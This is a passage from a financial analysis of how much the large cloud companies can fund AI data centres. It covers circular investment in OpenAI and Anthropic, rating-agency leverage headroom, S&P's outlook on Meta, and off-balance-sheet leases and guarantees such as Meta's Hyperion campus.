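### OpenAI and Anthropic as customers

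A large part of cloud companies' AI revenue comes from a few AI labs, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies themselves provided some of the money these labs spend on computing.

In a hypothetical example, a cloud company buys $10 of new shares in an AI lab, which spends the $10 on the company's computing. Supplying that computing costs the company $4 in electricity and staff, so its operating cash flow rises by $6. Free cash flow also rises by $6, because the share purchase is recorded under investing activities but isn't capex, even though the company's bank balance has fallen by $4.

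Microsoft both owns part of OpenAI and sells it cloud services. Their agreement of October 2025 gave Microsoft a 27% stake worth $135 billion and committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Azure services, according to Parameter. At the latest pace of about $40 billion a year, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend that much. Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic. When such stakes rise in value, the owner's reported profit increases, but it receives no cash until it sells. These gains added $9.5 billion before tax to Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.2 billion to Microsoft's in the second quarter of 2026.

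OpenAI must account for at least about 32% of Microsoft's backlog. The backlog grew 84% in the year to June, from about $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. If none of the earlier backlog came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts grew to about $461 billion, leaving $217 billion for OpenAI. If some of it did, OpenAI's current share is higher. The same calculation isn't possible from Amazon's and Alphabet's headline backlogs, but FactSet (2026) finds that the large cloud companies depend on OpenAI and Anthropic.

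In November 2025, S&P warned that investments linking OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave could create artificial demand. Wilson (2025) reports in *S&P: AI Spending Balloons Despite Bubble Concerns* that OpenAI had by then promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, while its revenue was in the tens of billions. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown to $100 billion a year by July 2026. Outside customers now pay the two companies enough to cover large computing bills, so circular investment alone is an implausible explanation for cloud growth. The backlogs are still risky because the contracts depend on revenue continuing to grow for years.

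The estimate of legacy cash flow excludes the AI laboratories' payments, wherever the laboratories got the money, so circular funding does not inflate it. Circular funding mainly affects total operating cash flow, and therefore any forecast that extends recent growth.

The four companies also buy from one another. Amazon lists Meta among its new AWS customers, and FactSet reports that Meta has agreed to use Google's AI chips. Meta pays for such purchases largely with advertising money. This is AI revenue for Amazon or Alphabet, but it only moves legacy cash from one of the four companies to another.

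### What the companies must pay first

Not all legacy cash flow is available for building AI data centres, because companies have other uses for it, some unavoidable and some optional.

| Claim | Does operating cash flow already deduct it? | Can the company cut it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | yes | no, though it falls when profit falls |
| Interest | mostly | no, and it rises with borrowing |
| Replacing equipment for older businesses | no | it can delay some purchases |
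| Dividends | no | yes, but shareholders expect them |
| Buybacks that offset shares paid to staff | no | yes, but existing shareholders then own less |
| Tax the company pays when staff receive shares | no | it can raise the money by selling shares |

Operating cash flow does not deduct all interest. While a data centre is under construction, a company may add the interest on its funding to the cost of the building, and that interest appears as capex.

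Paying employees in shares uses no cash at the time, so accountants add the expense back when they calculate operating cash flow. If the company then buys back the same number of shares to keep existing shareholders' stakes from shrinking, it spends cash, but that spending appears under financing. Several of the companies have largely stopped these buybacks, which frees the cash but lets existing shareholders' stakes shrink.

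When staff receive shares, the company may also keep some of them and pay the employees' tax in cash. FactSet reports that $40 billion of the share sales Alphabet announced in June 2026 will mainly cover these taxes. FactSet describes this as an administrative change, but it leaves Alphabet with cash it can invest instead of paying to tax authorities.

The cost of replacing equipment is the hardest claim on that cash to estimate. FactSet estimates that processors and servers will make up about 60% of capex in 2026 at the four companies and Oracle, up from 43% in 2022, and will cost $380 billion. Replacing those 2026 purchases would cost an average of $76 billion a year at constant prices if they last five years, or $127 billion a year if they last three. FactSet finds some support for the longer life in the rental and second-hand prices of Nvidia chips released three to six years ago, although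 today's shortage of computing power is helping to keep those prices up.

A company whose AI products were failing would not have to replace all those chips, only maintain the equipment its older businesses use. The five companies' total capex in their 2020 financial years, $95 billion, gives a rough idea of what that would cost annually. Some of that money paid for growth, so it overstates maintenance at the time, but the older businesses are now larger and equipment costs more. Meta's advertising also runs partly on AI hardware, so some of the newer equipment would need replacing too.

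### How tax deductions raise cash flow during a boom

A 2025 US tax law again lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment, including chips and servers, in the year they start using it. In their published accounts, the companies still depreciate the equipment over several years, so during a building boom they pay less tax than they would on their reported profits.

Suppose a company buys chips for $100 and pays tax at the US federal rate of 21%. Deducting the full $100 immediately saves $21 in the first year, while spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves $4.20 a year. Choosing the immediate deduction instead raises operating cash flow by $16.80 in the first year and lowers it by $4.20 in each of the next four. The total tax is the same, but the company pays it later.

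A company that buys $100 of chips every year gets no further benefit from the fifth year onwards, because five overlapping deductions of $20 would also come to $100. The benefit lasts only while purchases grow. At 70% a year, the growth rate of capex on Epoch AI's trend line, it adds about 11.5% of the company's equipment spending to operating cash flow. On $380 billion of processors and servers, that could be up to $44 billion a year. The actual amount is probably lower, since the equipment must be in the United States and the company needs enough taxable profit to use the deduction.

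The legacy cash flow estimated above includes this tax saving, because it reduces tax on profits from the older businesses. But the companies get the saving only because they keep buying more equipment. If they held capex flat, most of the saving would fade over about four years, and if they stopped building, their tax bills would rise just as they were trying to save cash.

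## How much can the companies borrow before their credit ratings fall?

Based on S&P's figures from early 2026, Alphabet could have spent close to $300 billion of borrowed money before putting its credit rating at risk. Amazon and Meta have much less room, and under S&P's projections both could exceed their limits as early as 2027. This would cost either company little at first, because lenders charge only slightly more to companies rated a few grades lower. All four companies could therefore borrow well beyond these limits if they were willing to accept lower ratings.

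### Alphabet's headroom

A company's headroom depends on its threshold, its earnings and the debt it already has:

**headroom = (downgrade threshold × EBITDA) − adjusted net debt**

The part in brackets is the most net debt the company can carry without crossing the threshold.

In February 2026, S&P's threshold for Alphabet was a net debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 1.0x, and S&P forecast EBITDA of $216 billion. Alphabet had $46 billion of debt and $126 billion of cash, so its net debt was −$80 billion. Its headroom, the net debt it could add before reaching the threshold, was (1.0 × $216 billion) − (−$80 billion) = $296 billion.

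The permitted level of net debt was therefore $216 billion, or about $200 billion. Alphabet could have added $296 billion before reaching it, because it would first have used up $80 billion of net cash. Treating the $200 billion as the amount Alphabet could still borrow would understate its capacity by about a third.

Net debt rises when a company spends money, not when it borrows, because borrowing adds equal amounts of debt and cash. Alphabet could have reached the threshold by borrowing and spending $296 billion while leaving its existing cash untouched, or by spending all that cash and another $170 billion of borrowed money. A company of its size needs some cash on hand, so the realistic amount of new borrowing lies between the two.

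Alphabet has since sold shares, and each dollar raised adds a dollar of headroom. FactSet reports that $44.75 billion of the June share sale was for general purposes such as AI capex. Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Adding the first amount and subtracting the second gives headroom of about $336 billion, if S&P's threshold and EBITDA forecast still hold. Dividends, acquisitions and new leases would reduce that.

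Using the first part of this headroom is much less risky than using the last. As long as Alphabet has more cash than debt, a fall in EBITDA cannot push its leverage over the threshold. With net debt of $200 billion, its leverage would be 0.93x on S&P's EBITDA forecast, but 1.03x if EBITDA were 10% lower than forecast.

### Why data centres use up headroom even when they pay

At a threshold of 1.0x, a company that borrows another $100 must raise its annual EBITDA by $100 to keep its headroom unchanged. Hardly any data centre earns back its cost in a year, so borrowing to build one usually reduces headroom.

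Suppose a company borrows $100 to build a data centre that adds $25 a year to EBITDA. If the rating threshold is debt of 1.0x EBITDA, the data centre supports $25 of the debt, and the other $75 uses headroom from the company's older businesses. At a threshold of 4.0x, it would support the full $100. During construction the data centre adds nothing to EBITDA, so all $100 counts against the existing headroom under either threshold.

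A highly rated company that builds with borrowed money will therefore move closer to its downgrade threshold even if its AI projects are good investments. Its rising leverage is weak evidence that the AI spending is failing.

### How the limits differ between companies

In August 2026, S&P compared the four companies, Oracle and SpaceX with their rating thresholds. Nangle (2026) describes the results in the Financial Times article *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* The S&P ratings below come from that article, The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* and later news of Oracle's downgrade. The Moody's ratings come from the agency's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (February 2026).

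| | S&P rating | Moody's rating | S&P's downgrade threshold | One-grade cuts by S&P before the rating is junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Aaa | about 1.0x | 10 |
| Alphabet | AA+ | Aa2 | 1.0x in February | 9 |
| Amazon | AA | A1 | probably 1.0x–1.5x | 8 |
| Meta | AA− | Aa3 | 1.0x | 7 |
| Oracle | BBB− | Baa2 | 4.5x | 1 |

"Junk" means any rating below BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Amazon's threshold in the table is the range FactSet gives as typical for companies with similar ratings.

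The debt threshold for a downgrade depends on a company's business as well as its current rating. Agencies usually tolerate more debt at lower grades, yet Meta has the same threshold as Microsoft, which is rated three grades higher. S&P probably allows Meta less debt than its grade alone would suggest because nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising.

Alphabet has the most room to borrow before its rating falls. Nangle reads S&P's chart as showing Amazon on track to lose its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings pick up or its capex slows. Amazon's capex and cloud earnings are both still rising, so whether it keeps the rating depends on which grows faster.

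A downgrade by S&P would matter less to Amazon than it might sound. Amazon was already borrowing with an A1 rating from Moody's, which is equivalent to A+ on S&P's scale and two grades below its S&P rating of AA. FactSet reports that investors ordered 2.5 times as many bonds as Amazon offered in a recent $25 billion sale. The ratio was 3.2 in March, so demand was strong but weakening.

### What S&P has to assume

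Projected headroom depends on how much AI will earn, and S&P has little evidence on that. Its analysts often see confidential company information, but Nangle reports that none of the six companies quantifies its return on AI investment. S&P's central forecast therefore assumes that the investment pays off. According to S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), revenue in S&P's models generally accelerates and capex growth slows from 2028. A company whose earnings stayed at their current level would run out of headroom sooner than S&P projects.

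S&P's forecast that all six companies will have negative free operating cash flow looks too pessimistic for Microsoft in 2026, given Microsoft's large surplus so far. S&P's adjustments might explain some of the difference, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

Capex forecasts have changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected the four companies and Oracle to spend about $750 billion that year and $1 trillion a year by 2029, according to The DESK. By August it expected more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, though that total also includes SpaceX. Moody's expects the four companies, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 and to rely more on debt, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). If a company spends $20 billion more than forecast and its earnings do not change, its headroom shrinks by $20 billion.

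The calculation may also miss some debt, because S&P thinks the largest technology companies probably have AI-linked liabilities that nobody has yet identified (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). According to 华尔街见闻, Mark Habib, who leads S&P's digital infrastructure work, was referring to arrangements in which a large company in effect guarantees a data-centre project or a smaller AI firm. S&P had no estimate of the total amount.

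Rating agencies may not count a guarantee as debt even when they know about it. IFR reports that S&P added no debt for Meta's guarantee on a data centre because an appraisal valued the building well above the guaranteed amount. If the appraised value fell, S&P could add the debt, and Meta would be able to borrow less before a downgrade even if it had taken on no new loans.

These risks could also occur together. S&P warned in an August report that a default by one party in the interconnected financing of AI would affect its lenders, guarantors and suppliers, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). A fall in demand for AI could therefore reduce a cloud company's EBITDA and turn its guarantees into debts at the same time. Estimates that change one input and hold the others steady will overstate how much the company could borrow in a real downturn before its rating fell.

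### S&P's warning to Meta

On 19 October 2026, Habib saw no need to change any of the ratings. Eleven days later, S&P kept Meta's rating at AA− but changed its outlook from stable to negative. A negative outlook means that S&P could lower the rating within about two years, not that a downgrade is imminent, as IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains.

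Meta's leverage was about 0.1x in 2025. S&P thinks it could exceed 1.0x as early as 2027, and *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports a projection of 1.3x by 2028. The table uses S&P's forecasts from *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026). Subtracting each year's deficit from capex gives the operating cash flow that the forecasts imply.

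| Meta, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 140 | more than 225 | 252 |
| Free operating cash flow | −22 | −71 | −39 |
| Implied operating cash flow | 118 | at least 154 | 213 |

*S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a republished Reuters report, instead gives the 2026 deficit as $39 billion. Meta's results fit a deficit of $22 billion better, because its third-quarter shortfall and the shortfall its spending plan implies for the fourth quarter total at most $24 billion. The $39 billion is probably the 2028 figure.

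S&P's forecasts imply that Meta's operating cash flow will grow by about 34% a year between 2026 and 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew by only about 9%. If it grew by 20% a year, with the same capex, the deficits would be about $83 billion in 2027 and $82 billion in 2028, together $55 billion more than S&P forecasts. S&P's negative outlook is therefore based on forecasts that already include a strong improvement in Meta's business.

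Cash deficits explain only part of the rise in leverage. Meta plans to sell $97.5 billion of new shares, which would cover the combined $93 billion deficit for 2026 and 2027. S&P expects Meta to fund the 2028 deficit of only $39 billion entirely with debt. Meta's operations bring in $131 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Even if EBITDA were no higher than that in 2028, leverage of 1.3x would mean adjusted net debt of about $170 billion.

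Most of the rest probably comes from leases. S&P attributes the increase in leverage mainly to Meta's leasing of data-centre capacity, and Moody's adds such leases to a company's adjusted debt once they begin. Leases can therefore use up a company's room to borrow even while its bond debt stays modest. Meta had $80.9 billion of long-term debt at the end of September.

S&P is also concerned about how Meta will earn a return on its spending. Without a large cloud business, Meta is relying on better advertising and new products such as its Muse agents, and S&P does not know when these will bring in much more than they cost. In July, FactSet cited reports that Meta was planning to rent out spare computing capacity. This would partly protect Meta if its own products disappointed, but only while other companies were short of computing power.

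Meta told Reuters that it "respectfully" disagreed with S&P about its ability to make money from AI. It sees "significant product and business opportunities" that support its credit profile. It told Fortune that AI was already increasing engagement and improving advertisers' returns. Its third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, which somewhat supports this reply. But S&P's forecasts already allow for rapid growth, and Meta did not address the leases or how much it will spend in 2027, which it has yet to disclose.

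S&P says it could lower Meta's rating if leverage stays above 1.0x and free operating cash flow is still negative after 2028, according to 金融界's *标普将Meta AA-评级展望调至负面，称AI支出加大资产负债表压力* (2026). Crossing 1.0x would therefore not automatically lead to a downgrade. S&P could also lower the rating earlier if it lost confidence in Meta's AI strategy. It already projects leverage above 1.0x, so the rating probably depends on whether cash flow recovers in time. S&P expects capex to level off after 2028 but warns that high spending could keep cash flow negative for longer.

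### Is the threshold a real ceiling?

Rating committees can make exceptions, and a lower rating usually raises a company's borrowing costs only slightly. Investors measure the difference by the spread, the extra yield a company's bonds pay over US government bonds of similar maturity. In late 2025, spreads in ICE BofA's US corporate bond indexes were roughly 0.5 percentage points for AA companies, 0.7 for A and 1.0 for BBB.

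At those spreads, a downgrade from AA to A would cost Amazon an extra $400 million a year on $200 billion of new debt, and a downgrade to BBB would cost an extra $1 billion a year. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capex in 2026. Its existing fixed-rate bonds would generally keep their current rates, so a downgrade would raise its interest bill only gradually.

The penalty can grow quickly in a crisis, as it did in March 2020, when the BBB spread rose to nearly five percentage points. A borrower that investors distrust can also pay more than others with the same rating, so these averages understate what a company might pay if its rating fell because its AI investments were failing.

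The most damaging downgrade is the one from investment grade to junk, because many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell. Oracle is one grade above that line, and S&P expects its leverage to be in the mid-4x range in its 2027 financial year, according to PPC Land. Nangle estimates that the main indexes include about $117 billion of Oracle's dollar bonds, all of which would lose their investment-grade status. The four larger companies are at least seven grades above junk, so they could be downgraded several times without the same forced selling.

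Lenders would still limit how much the companies could borrow, mainly based on their earnings. Chen Lian and Yueran Ma (2021) found in *Anatomy of Corporate Borrowing Constraints* that about 20% of the debt of US nonfinancial companies, by value, is backed by specific assets, such as property or equipment that a lender could seize and sell. The other 80% is backed mainly by the cash flow of the business. Specialised equipment often sells for little, so lenders rely more on the business continuing to earn enough to pay them.

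Lian and Ma also find that loan contracts commonly cap a company's debt at a multiple of EBITDA. If a borrower exceeds the cap, its lenders can demand repayment, so it may have to renegotiate with them. Crossing a rating threshold gives lenders no such right, and large, highly rated companies mostly borrow through bonds with no earnings test. For the four companies, the 1.0x threshold is therefore much less strict than the limits in many corporate loans.

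This research also suggests that a fall in advertising revenue would hurt the companies' borrowing most, because it would reduce their borrowing capacity at once. A fall in the resale price of AI chips would do only limited damage to a company that borrows against its whole business, since it would not reduce EBITDA directly. Lenders to a separate company that owns a single data centre have less protection, because they depend on that building and its tenant.

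The next table shows what the companies could borrow if they accepted higher leverage. Alphabet's figures use the February inputs. Interest on its permitted net debt is shown at 5% and at 7%. The higher rate is close to the 6.9% yield on Oracle's ten-year bonds.

| Leverage limit | Alphabet's permitted net debt, $ billion | Alphabet's headroom, $ billion | Alphabet's yearly interest, $ billion | Interest as a share of EBITDA | Headroom of the four companies, $ billion |
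|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0x | 216 | 296 | 11–15 | 5–7% | 330–660 |
| 2.0x | 432 | 512 | 22–30 | 10–14% | 990–1,320 |
| 3.0x | 648 | 728 | 32–45 | 15–21% | 1,650–1,980 |

The estimates for the four companies are rougher. They use the group's operating cash flow of about $660 billion in place of EBITDA, which is probably higher because it is measured before tax and interest. They are also based on the assumption that adjusted net debt is between zero and half of that cash flow. FactSet found in July that each company's net leverage was well below its threshold, but leases have added to debt since then.

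The group total overstates how much the companies could borrow. Meta can't borrow against Alphabet's headroom, so the first company could reach its limit while the group still had hundreds of billions of dollars left.

Higher limits make borrowing capacity more sensitive to earnings. If Alphabet's EBITDA fell by 10%, its borrowing capacity would shrink by $22 billion at a limit of 1.0x EBITDA and by $65 billion at 3.0x. A company that had borrowed up to the higher limit would also have less cash left after interest to pay down its debt.

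At 3.0x, Alphabet's leverage would be well below the 4.5x that S&P allows Oracle at the bottom of investment grade. Alphabet's rating would probably fall several notches, but the company could still pay its interest several times over.

The companies may stop borrowing long before lenders force them to. Alphabet launched an $84.75 billion share sale even though S&P's inputs suggested it could borrow about $300 billion and keep its rating, so its managers apparently wanted a larger cushion than S&P requires. FactSet thinks raising equity early preserves room to borrow without a downgrade and secures money before OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public.

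Shareholders can also object while a rating is still safe. Estrada reports that Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record in October, after the company announced a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow, even though it had more room to borrow before a downgrade than any of its rivals.

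## How much have they already promised through leases and guarantees?

By mid-2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had signed contracts that could cost them about $2.8 trillion. Roughly $1.1 trillion of that is rent on data centres that landlords have yet to hand over, nearly $1.6 trillion is for future purchases such as chips, and $137 billion is guarantees. Moody's does not count most of the $2.8 trillion as debt. The companies' adjusted debt was about $770 billion.

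The rent limits further borrowing the most, because rating agencies add it to a company's debt when the lease begins. Much of the purchase total is capex the companies have not paid yet, so adding it to a capex forecast would count it twice.

### How a data centre stays off the tenant's books

A technology company that wants a data centre without borrowing for it can arrange for someone else to borrow. A typical deal has five steps:

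1. An investment firm or developer sets up a separate company, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), whose only business is to own the data centre.
2. The technology company signs a lease that starts when the building is ready, often two or three years later.
3. If the lease is short, the technology company may add a **residual value guarantee**. If it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount, it pays the owner the difference.
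4. The SPV borrows on the strength of the lease and the guarantee, and builds the data centre.
5. The tenant moves in, installs its chips and pays rent, which the SPV uses to repay its lenders.

Lenders rely on the tenant's credit from the fourth step, but the tenant pays no rent and records no lease debt until the fifth. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) make the same point about suppliers, which can also borrow against a hyperscaler's promise to buy from them.

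Besides its accounting advantages, leasing lets a company leave construction to the developer and move out when the lease ends. But a tenant cannot sell a leased data centre or use it as collateral, so Moody's expects heavy leasing to make the companies less flexible if the industry changes quickly.

When the lease begins, accountants record the present value of the rent, which is the sum that would cover all the payments if it earned interest until they fell due. They normally count only the initial term, so a shorter term adds less debt. The invented company from the first section has EBITDA of 120, adjusted debt of 72 and a downgrade threshold of 1.0x. If it rents a building for 10 a year, a 15-year lease at 5% interest adds 104 to its debt and raises leverage to about 1.5x. A four-year lease at the same rent adds only 35 and leaves leverage at 0.9x, even if the company plans to stay for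 15 years.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. According to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), Meta raised $27.3 billion of debt through Beignet Investor, an SPV it owns jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital.

Moody's quotes the terms from Meta's filings. The leases start in 2029 and run for four years, with total rent of about $12.3 billion. Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in all. It also gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

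Four years of rent would repay only a small part of the debt. The rent averages $3.1 billion a year. If the debt carried 6% interest, the SPV would spend $1.6 billion of the first year's rent on interest. Even with no running costs, it would have repaid only about $6 billion by the end of the fourth year, leaving more than $21 billion outstanding. The lenders therefore need Meta either to renew or to pay under the guarantee. The guaranteed value starts slightly above the amount of debt, which suggests the parties set it to protect the lenders.

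Meta's total cost depends on when it leaves and on what the campus is worth at the time.

| What Meta does | What it pays, $ billion, before discounting |
|---|---|
| Leaves after four years, with the campus worth at least the guaranteed value | 12.3 |
| Leaves after four years, with the campus worth $10 billion less than the guaranteed value | 22.3 |
| Leaves after four years, with the campus worth nothing | at most about 40 |
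| Stays for 20 years at the same rent | about 62 |

Meta discloses the $12.3 billion as a future commitment. At the end of 2025, it had recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged that payment was not probable.

### Why neither cost appears in the accounts

Under US accounting rules, a tenant counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70%. Data-centre tenants can fairly argue that they are less certain than that. Their chips last four to six years, so a tenant that renews may also have to buy new ones, which is a much larger decision than the lease.

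Accounting rules normally require a company to record a guarantee at its fair value from the start, but they make an exception for a residual value guarantee inside a lease. The tenant records an expected payment only if it will probably leave and the building will probably be worth less than the guaranteed amount.

Suppose a tenant has a 60% chance of renewing its lease. Because that is below 70%, the tenant doesn't record the extra rent on its balance sheet. It doesn't record the guarantee either, because a 40% chance of leaving isn't "probable". But it must do one or the other. If renewing costs 12 in rent and leaving costs 10 under the guarantee, its balance sheet omits an expected payment of 11.2.

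A guarantee payment is worse for the tenant than rent because it buys nothing, whereas rent buys the use of a building. But a lender estimating how much cash the company will have in 2033 would want to know about both.

### Where S&P and Moody's disagree

S&P and Moody's both count ordinary leases as debt, but they disagree about what a company owes beyond a short initial term.

S&P, hired by Beignet, analysed Hyperion in October 2025. IFR reports that S&P saw the campus's importance to Meta as a reason to count the SPV's debt as Meta's, but decided against it because the lease gives Meta enough freedom to leave. S&P also added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, relying on the campus's high appraisal.

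Four months later, Moody's wrote that it might count more debt for a tenant if it expected the tenant to renew its lease or pay under a guarantee. David Gonzales, a Moody's analyst, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics" of the deal. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but found it "especially challenging" to judge whether Meta should include the SPV in them.

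At 5% interest, counting four years of rent on the Hyperion campus would add about $11 billion to Meta's debt in 2029, while counting 20 years would add about $38 billion. Meta's operations bring in about $131 billion a year at the latest quarter's pace, so the $27 billion difference equals about 0.2x of leverage. Moody's has not committed to counting all 20 years, so its adjustment could be smaller.

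Moody's has the better argument about the guarantee. Meta would be most likely to leave Hyperion if demand for AI computing had fallen, which would also reduce the value of a huge, specialised data centre. An appraisal made during a shortage of computing power is therefore weak evidence of what the campus would be worth when Meta left. S&P's view of the lease is easier to defend, because Meta can leave after four years, and if the campus held its value, leaving would cost Meta less than it would cost an owner with its own debt.

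S&P may be moving closer to Moody's. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that S&P is reviewing how to treat contractual commitments that resemble debt.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of what the companies have promised range from under $1 trillion to $3.2 trillion. Most of the difference comes from when each estimate was made and what the analyst counted.

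Moody's February total is the lowest and covers only leases. At the end of 2025, the five companies owed $969 billion in future rent before discounting. Of this, $307 billion was for leases already running and $662 billion was for leases that had not yet started. The $662 billion equaled 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. Fortune (2026) notes that the $662 billion will reach the balance sheets over several years, as landlords finish the buildings.

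*After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports two estimates from July. Moody's total had by then reached $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centres still under construction. FactSet's figure of roughly $820 billion probably counts the same data centres. The remaining $380 billion or so in Moody's total probably includes leases already running, since it is close to February's figure for those, although Ma describes the whole $1.2 trillion as off-balance-sheet. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei arrived at $1.65 trillion by adding contracts to buy chips and servers.

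The later totals all include purchases. *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元* (杨) gives the breakdown of the $2.8 trillion total that Moody's published in September. The rating agency KBRA (2026) and the US Federal Reserve also include two chip companies, Nvidia and Broadcom. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the estimate in the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability.

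| Estimate | Published in 2026 | Companies | What it counts | Total | Leases not yet commenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February | five | all leases | $969 billion | $662 billion |
| Moody's, from Ma | July | hyperscalers | probably all leases | $1.2 trillion | more than $820 billion |
| Nikkei, from Ma | July | five | leases and purchases | $1.65 trillion | not separate |
| Morgan Stanley, from Axios | August | five for leases, seven for purchases | leases and purchases | $2.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
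| KBRA | August | seven | leases, purchases and guarantees | $3.2 trillion | not separate |
| Moody's, from 杨 | September | five | leases not yet commenced, purchases and guarantees | $2.8 trillion | more than $1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, from Lichtenberg | November | seven | leases not yet commenced, purchases and guarantees | more than $3 trillion | more than $1 trillion |

Moody's repeated the $2.8 trillion figure on 30 November, when it put the five companies' adjusted debt at about $770 billion, according to 界面新闻. That outlet describes all of the $2.8 trillion as additional to the debt, but 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) says only most of it is, so the two amounts may overlap slightly. Adjusted debt had risen by about $184 billion in six months, which is consistent with the nearly $200 billion of debt the companies issued in that period.

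The lease figures are close when they refer to the same date. Subtracting purchases and guarantees from the September total leaves $1.09 trillion, almost exactly Morgan Stanley's figure. Leases that had not yet started therefore grew from $231 billion at the end of 2024 to $662 billion a year later, and by about another $430 billion in the first half of 2026.

In present value, that six-month increase is about as large as the companies' capital spending over the same period. Spread evenly over 15 years and discounted at 5%, $430 billion of rent is worth about $300 billion today. By Fitzgerald's tally, the four companies other than Oracle spent about $305 billion on capex in those six months. Rent also covers the landlord's profit, so the leases will provide less than $300 billion worth of buildings. But capex alone still leaves out a large part of what the companies have agreed to pay for.

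The five companies' purchase commitments grew even faster, from $528 billion to $1.57 trillion. Axios reports that Alphabet's rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion in the latest quarter. That rise is about 60% of the five companies' increase if Morgan Stanley and Moody's count purchases the same way. Some of Alphabet's purchases may go into the AI systems it sells, so customers may eventually pay for them.

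All these totals depend on what companies disclose. If filings omit some guarantees, as S&P suspects according to EconoTimes, even the $3.2 trillion is incomplete.

### When the promises turn into cash payments and debt

The $2.8 trillion is more than four times the cash that the five companies and CoreWeave generated after dividends in the year to June 2026, which Moody's puts at $644 billion. But the companies will not have to pay it all at once, and they may never have to pay some of it.

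| Commitment | Five companies, mid-2026 | When the company pays | When it reduces room to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | about $1.1 trillion | over the life of the lease, after handover | at handover, when agencies add the present value to debt |
| Purchases | $1.57 trillion | mostly on delivery | when the company spends cash or borrows to pay |
| Guarantees | $137 billion | only if the conditions for payment are met | when an agency expects a payment |

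Leasing makes free cash flow look better in the early years and worse later. The tenant spends nothing on the building while the landlord builds it, so its capex is lower than if it built the data centre itself. Under an ordinary operating lease, the rent then reduces operating cash flow every year. If the $1.1 trillion covers an average of 15 years, it will cost about $73 billion a year once every lease is running, or $110 billion if the average is ten years. The four companies other than Oracle now generate about $660 billion a year. The tenants must also fill the leased buildings with chips, which adds to capex at about the time the rent begins.

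The effect on borrowing could be larger. Rent of $1.1 trillion, paid over 15 years and discounted at 5%, has a present value of about $760 billion. If Oracle owes a quarter of that, the other four companies will eventually add about $570 billion of lease debt. With net debt limited to 1.0x current earnings, they have room for only $330 billion to $660 billion more. The leases they have already signed could use most of that room before they borrow anything more for their own data centres.

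Earnings growth could make up for this. If the group's cash flow kept growing 23% a year, Epoch AI's trend rate, it would rise by about $570 billion in three years. At 1.0x, that would create just enough new room for all the leases. If cash flow grew 11.5% a year, it would rise by only about $255 billion, and the leases would use more than $300 billion of the existing room. Moody's also expects higher earnings to offset part of the new lease debt, but it calls the growth and profitability of the AI market uncertain.

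### Which promises can a company cancel?

KBRA separates fixed, debt-like obligations from contracts for capacity and from support that a company pays only in certain circumstances. It notes that the contracts differ in how easily a company can cancel them. The headline totals combine all of these, so it is hard to tell from them how quickly a company could reduce its payments.

Leases are usually hardest to escape during the initial term. A tenant might be able to withdraw before the lease begins if the landlord fails to deliver the building as agreed, but normally not just because its own plans have changed. Renewals are optional, so shorter leases give the companies more freedom to leave, though a tenant that has given a residual value guarantee may have to pay if it doesn't renew.

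Purchase contracts vary more. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes the money whether or not it wants the goods. Other contracts may allow cancellation for a fee, and Axios points out that the parties could renegotiate. A supplier will probably agree to new terms most readily while chips are scarce, because it can sell them to someone else. If demand for AI fell, the contracts would be hardest to escape, because many buyers would want to cancel at once and suppliers would have few other customers.

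A company cannot simply withdraw a guarantee, but it can sometimes avoid paying it by renewing the lease. Meta might renew its Hyperion lease for another four years even if it had little use for the campus, because the rent could be less than the guarantee payment.

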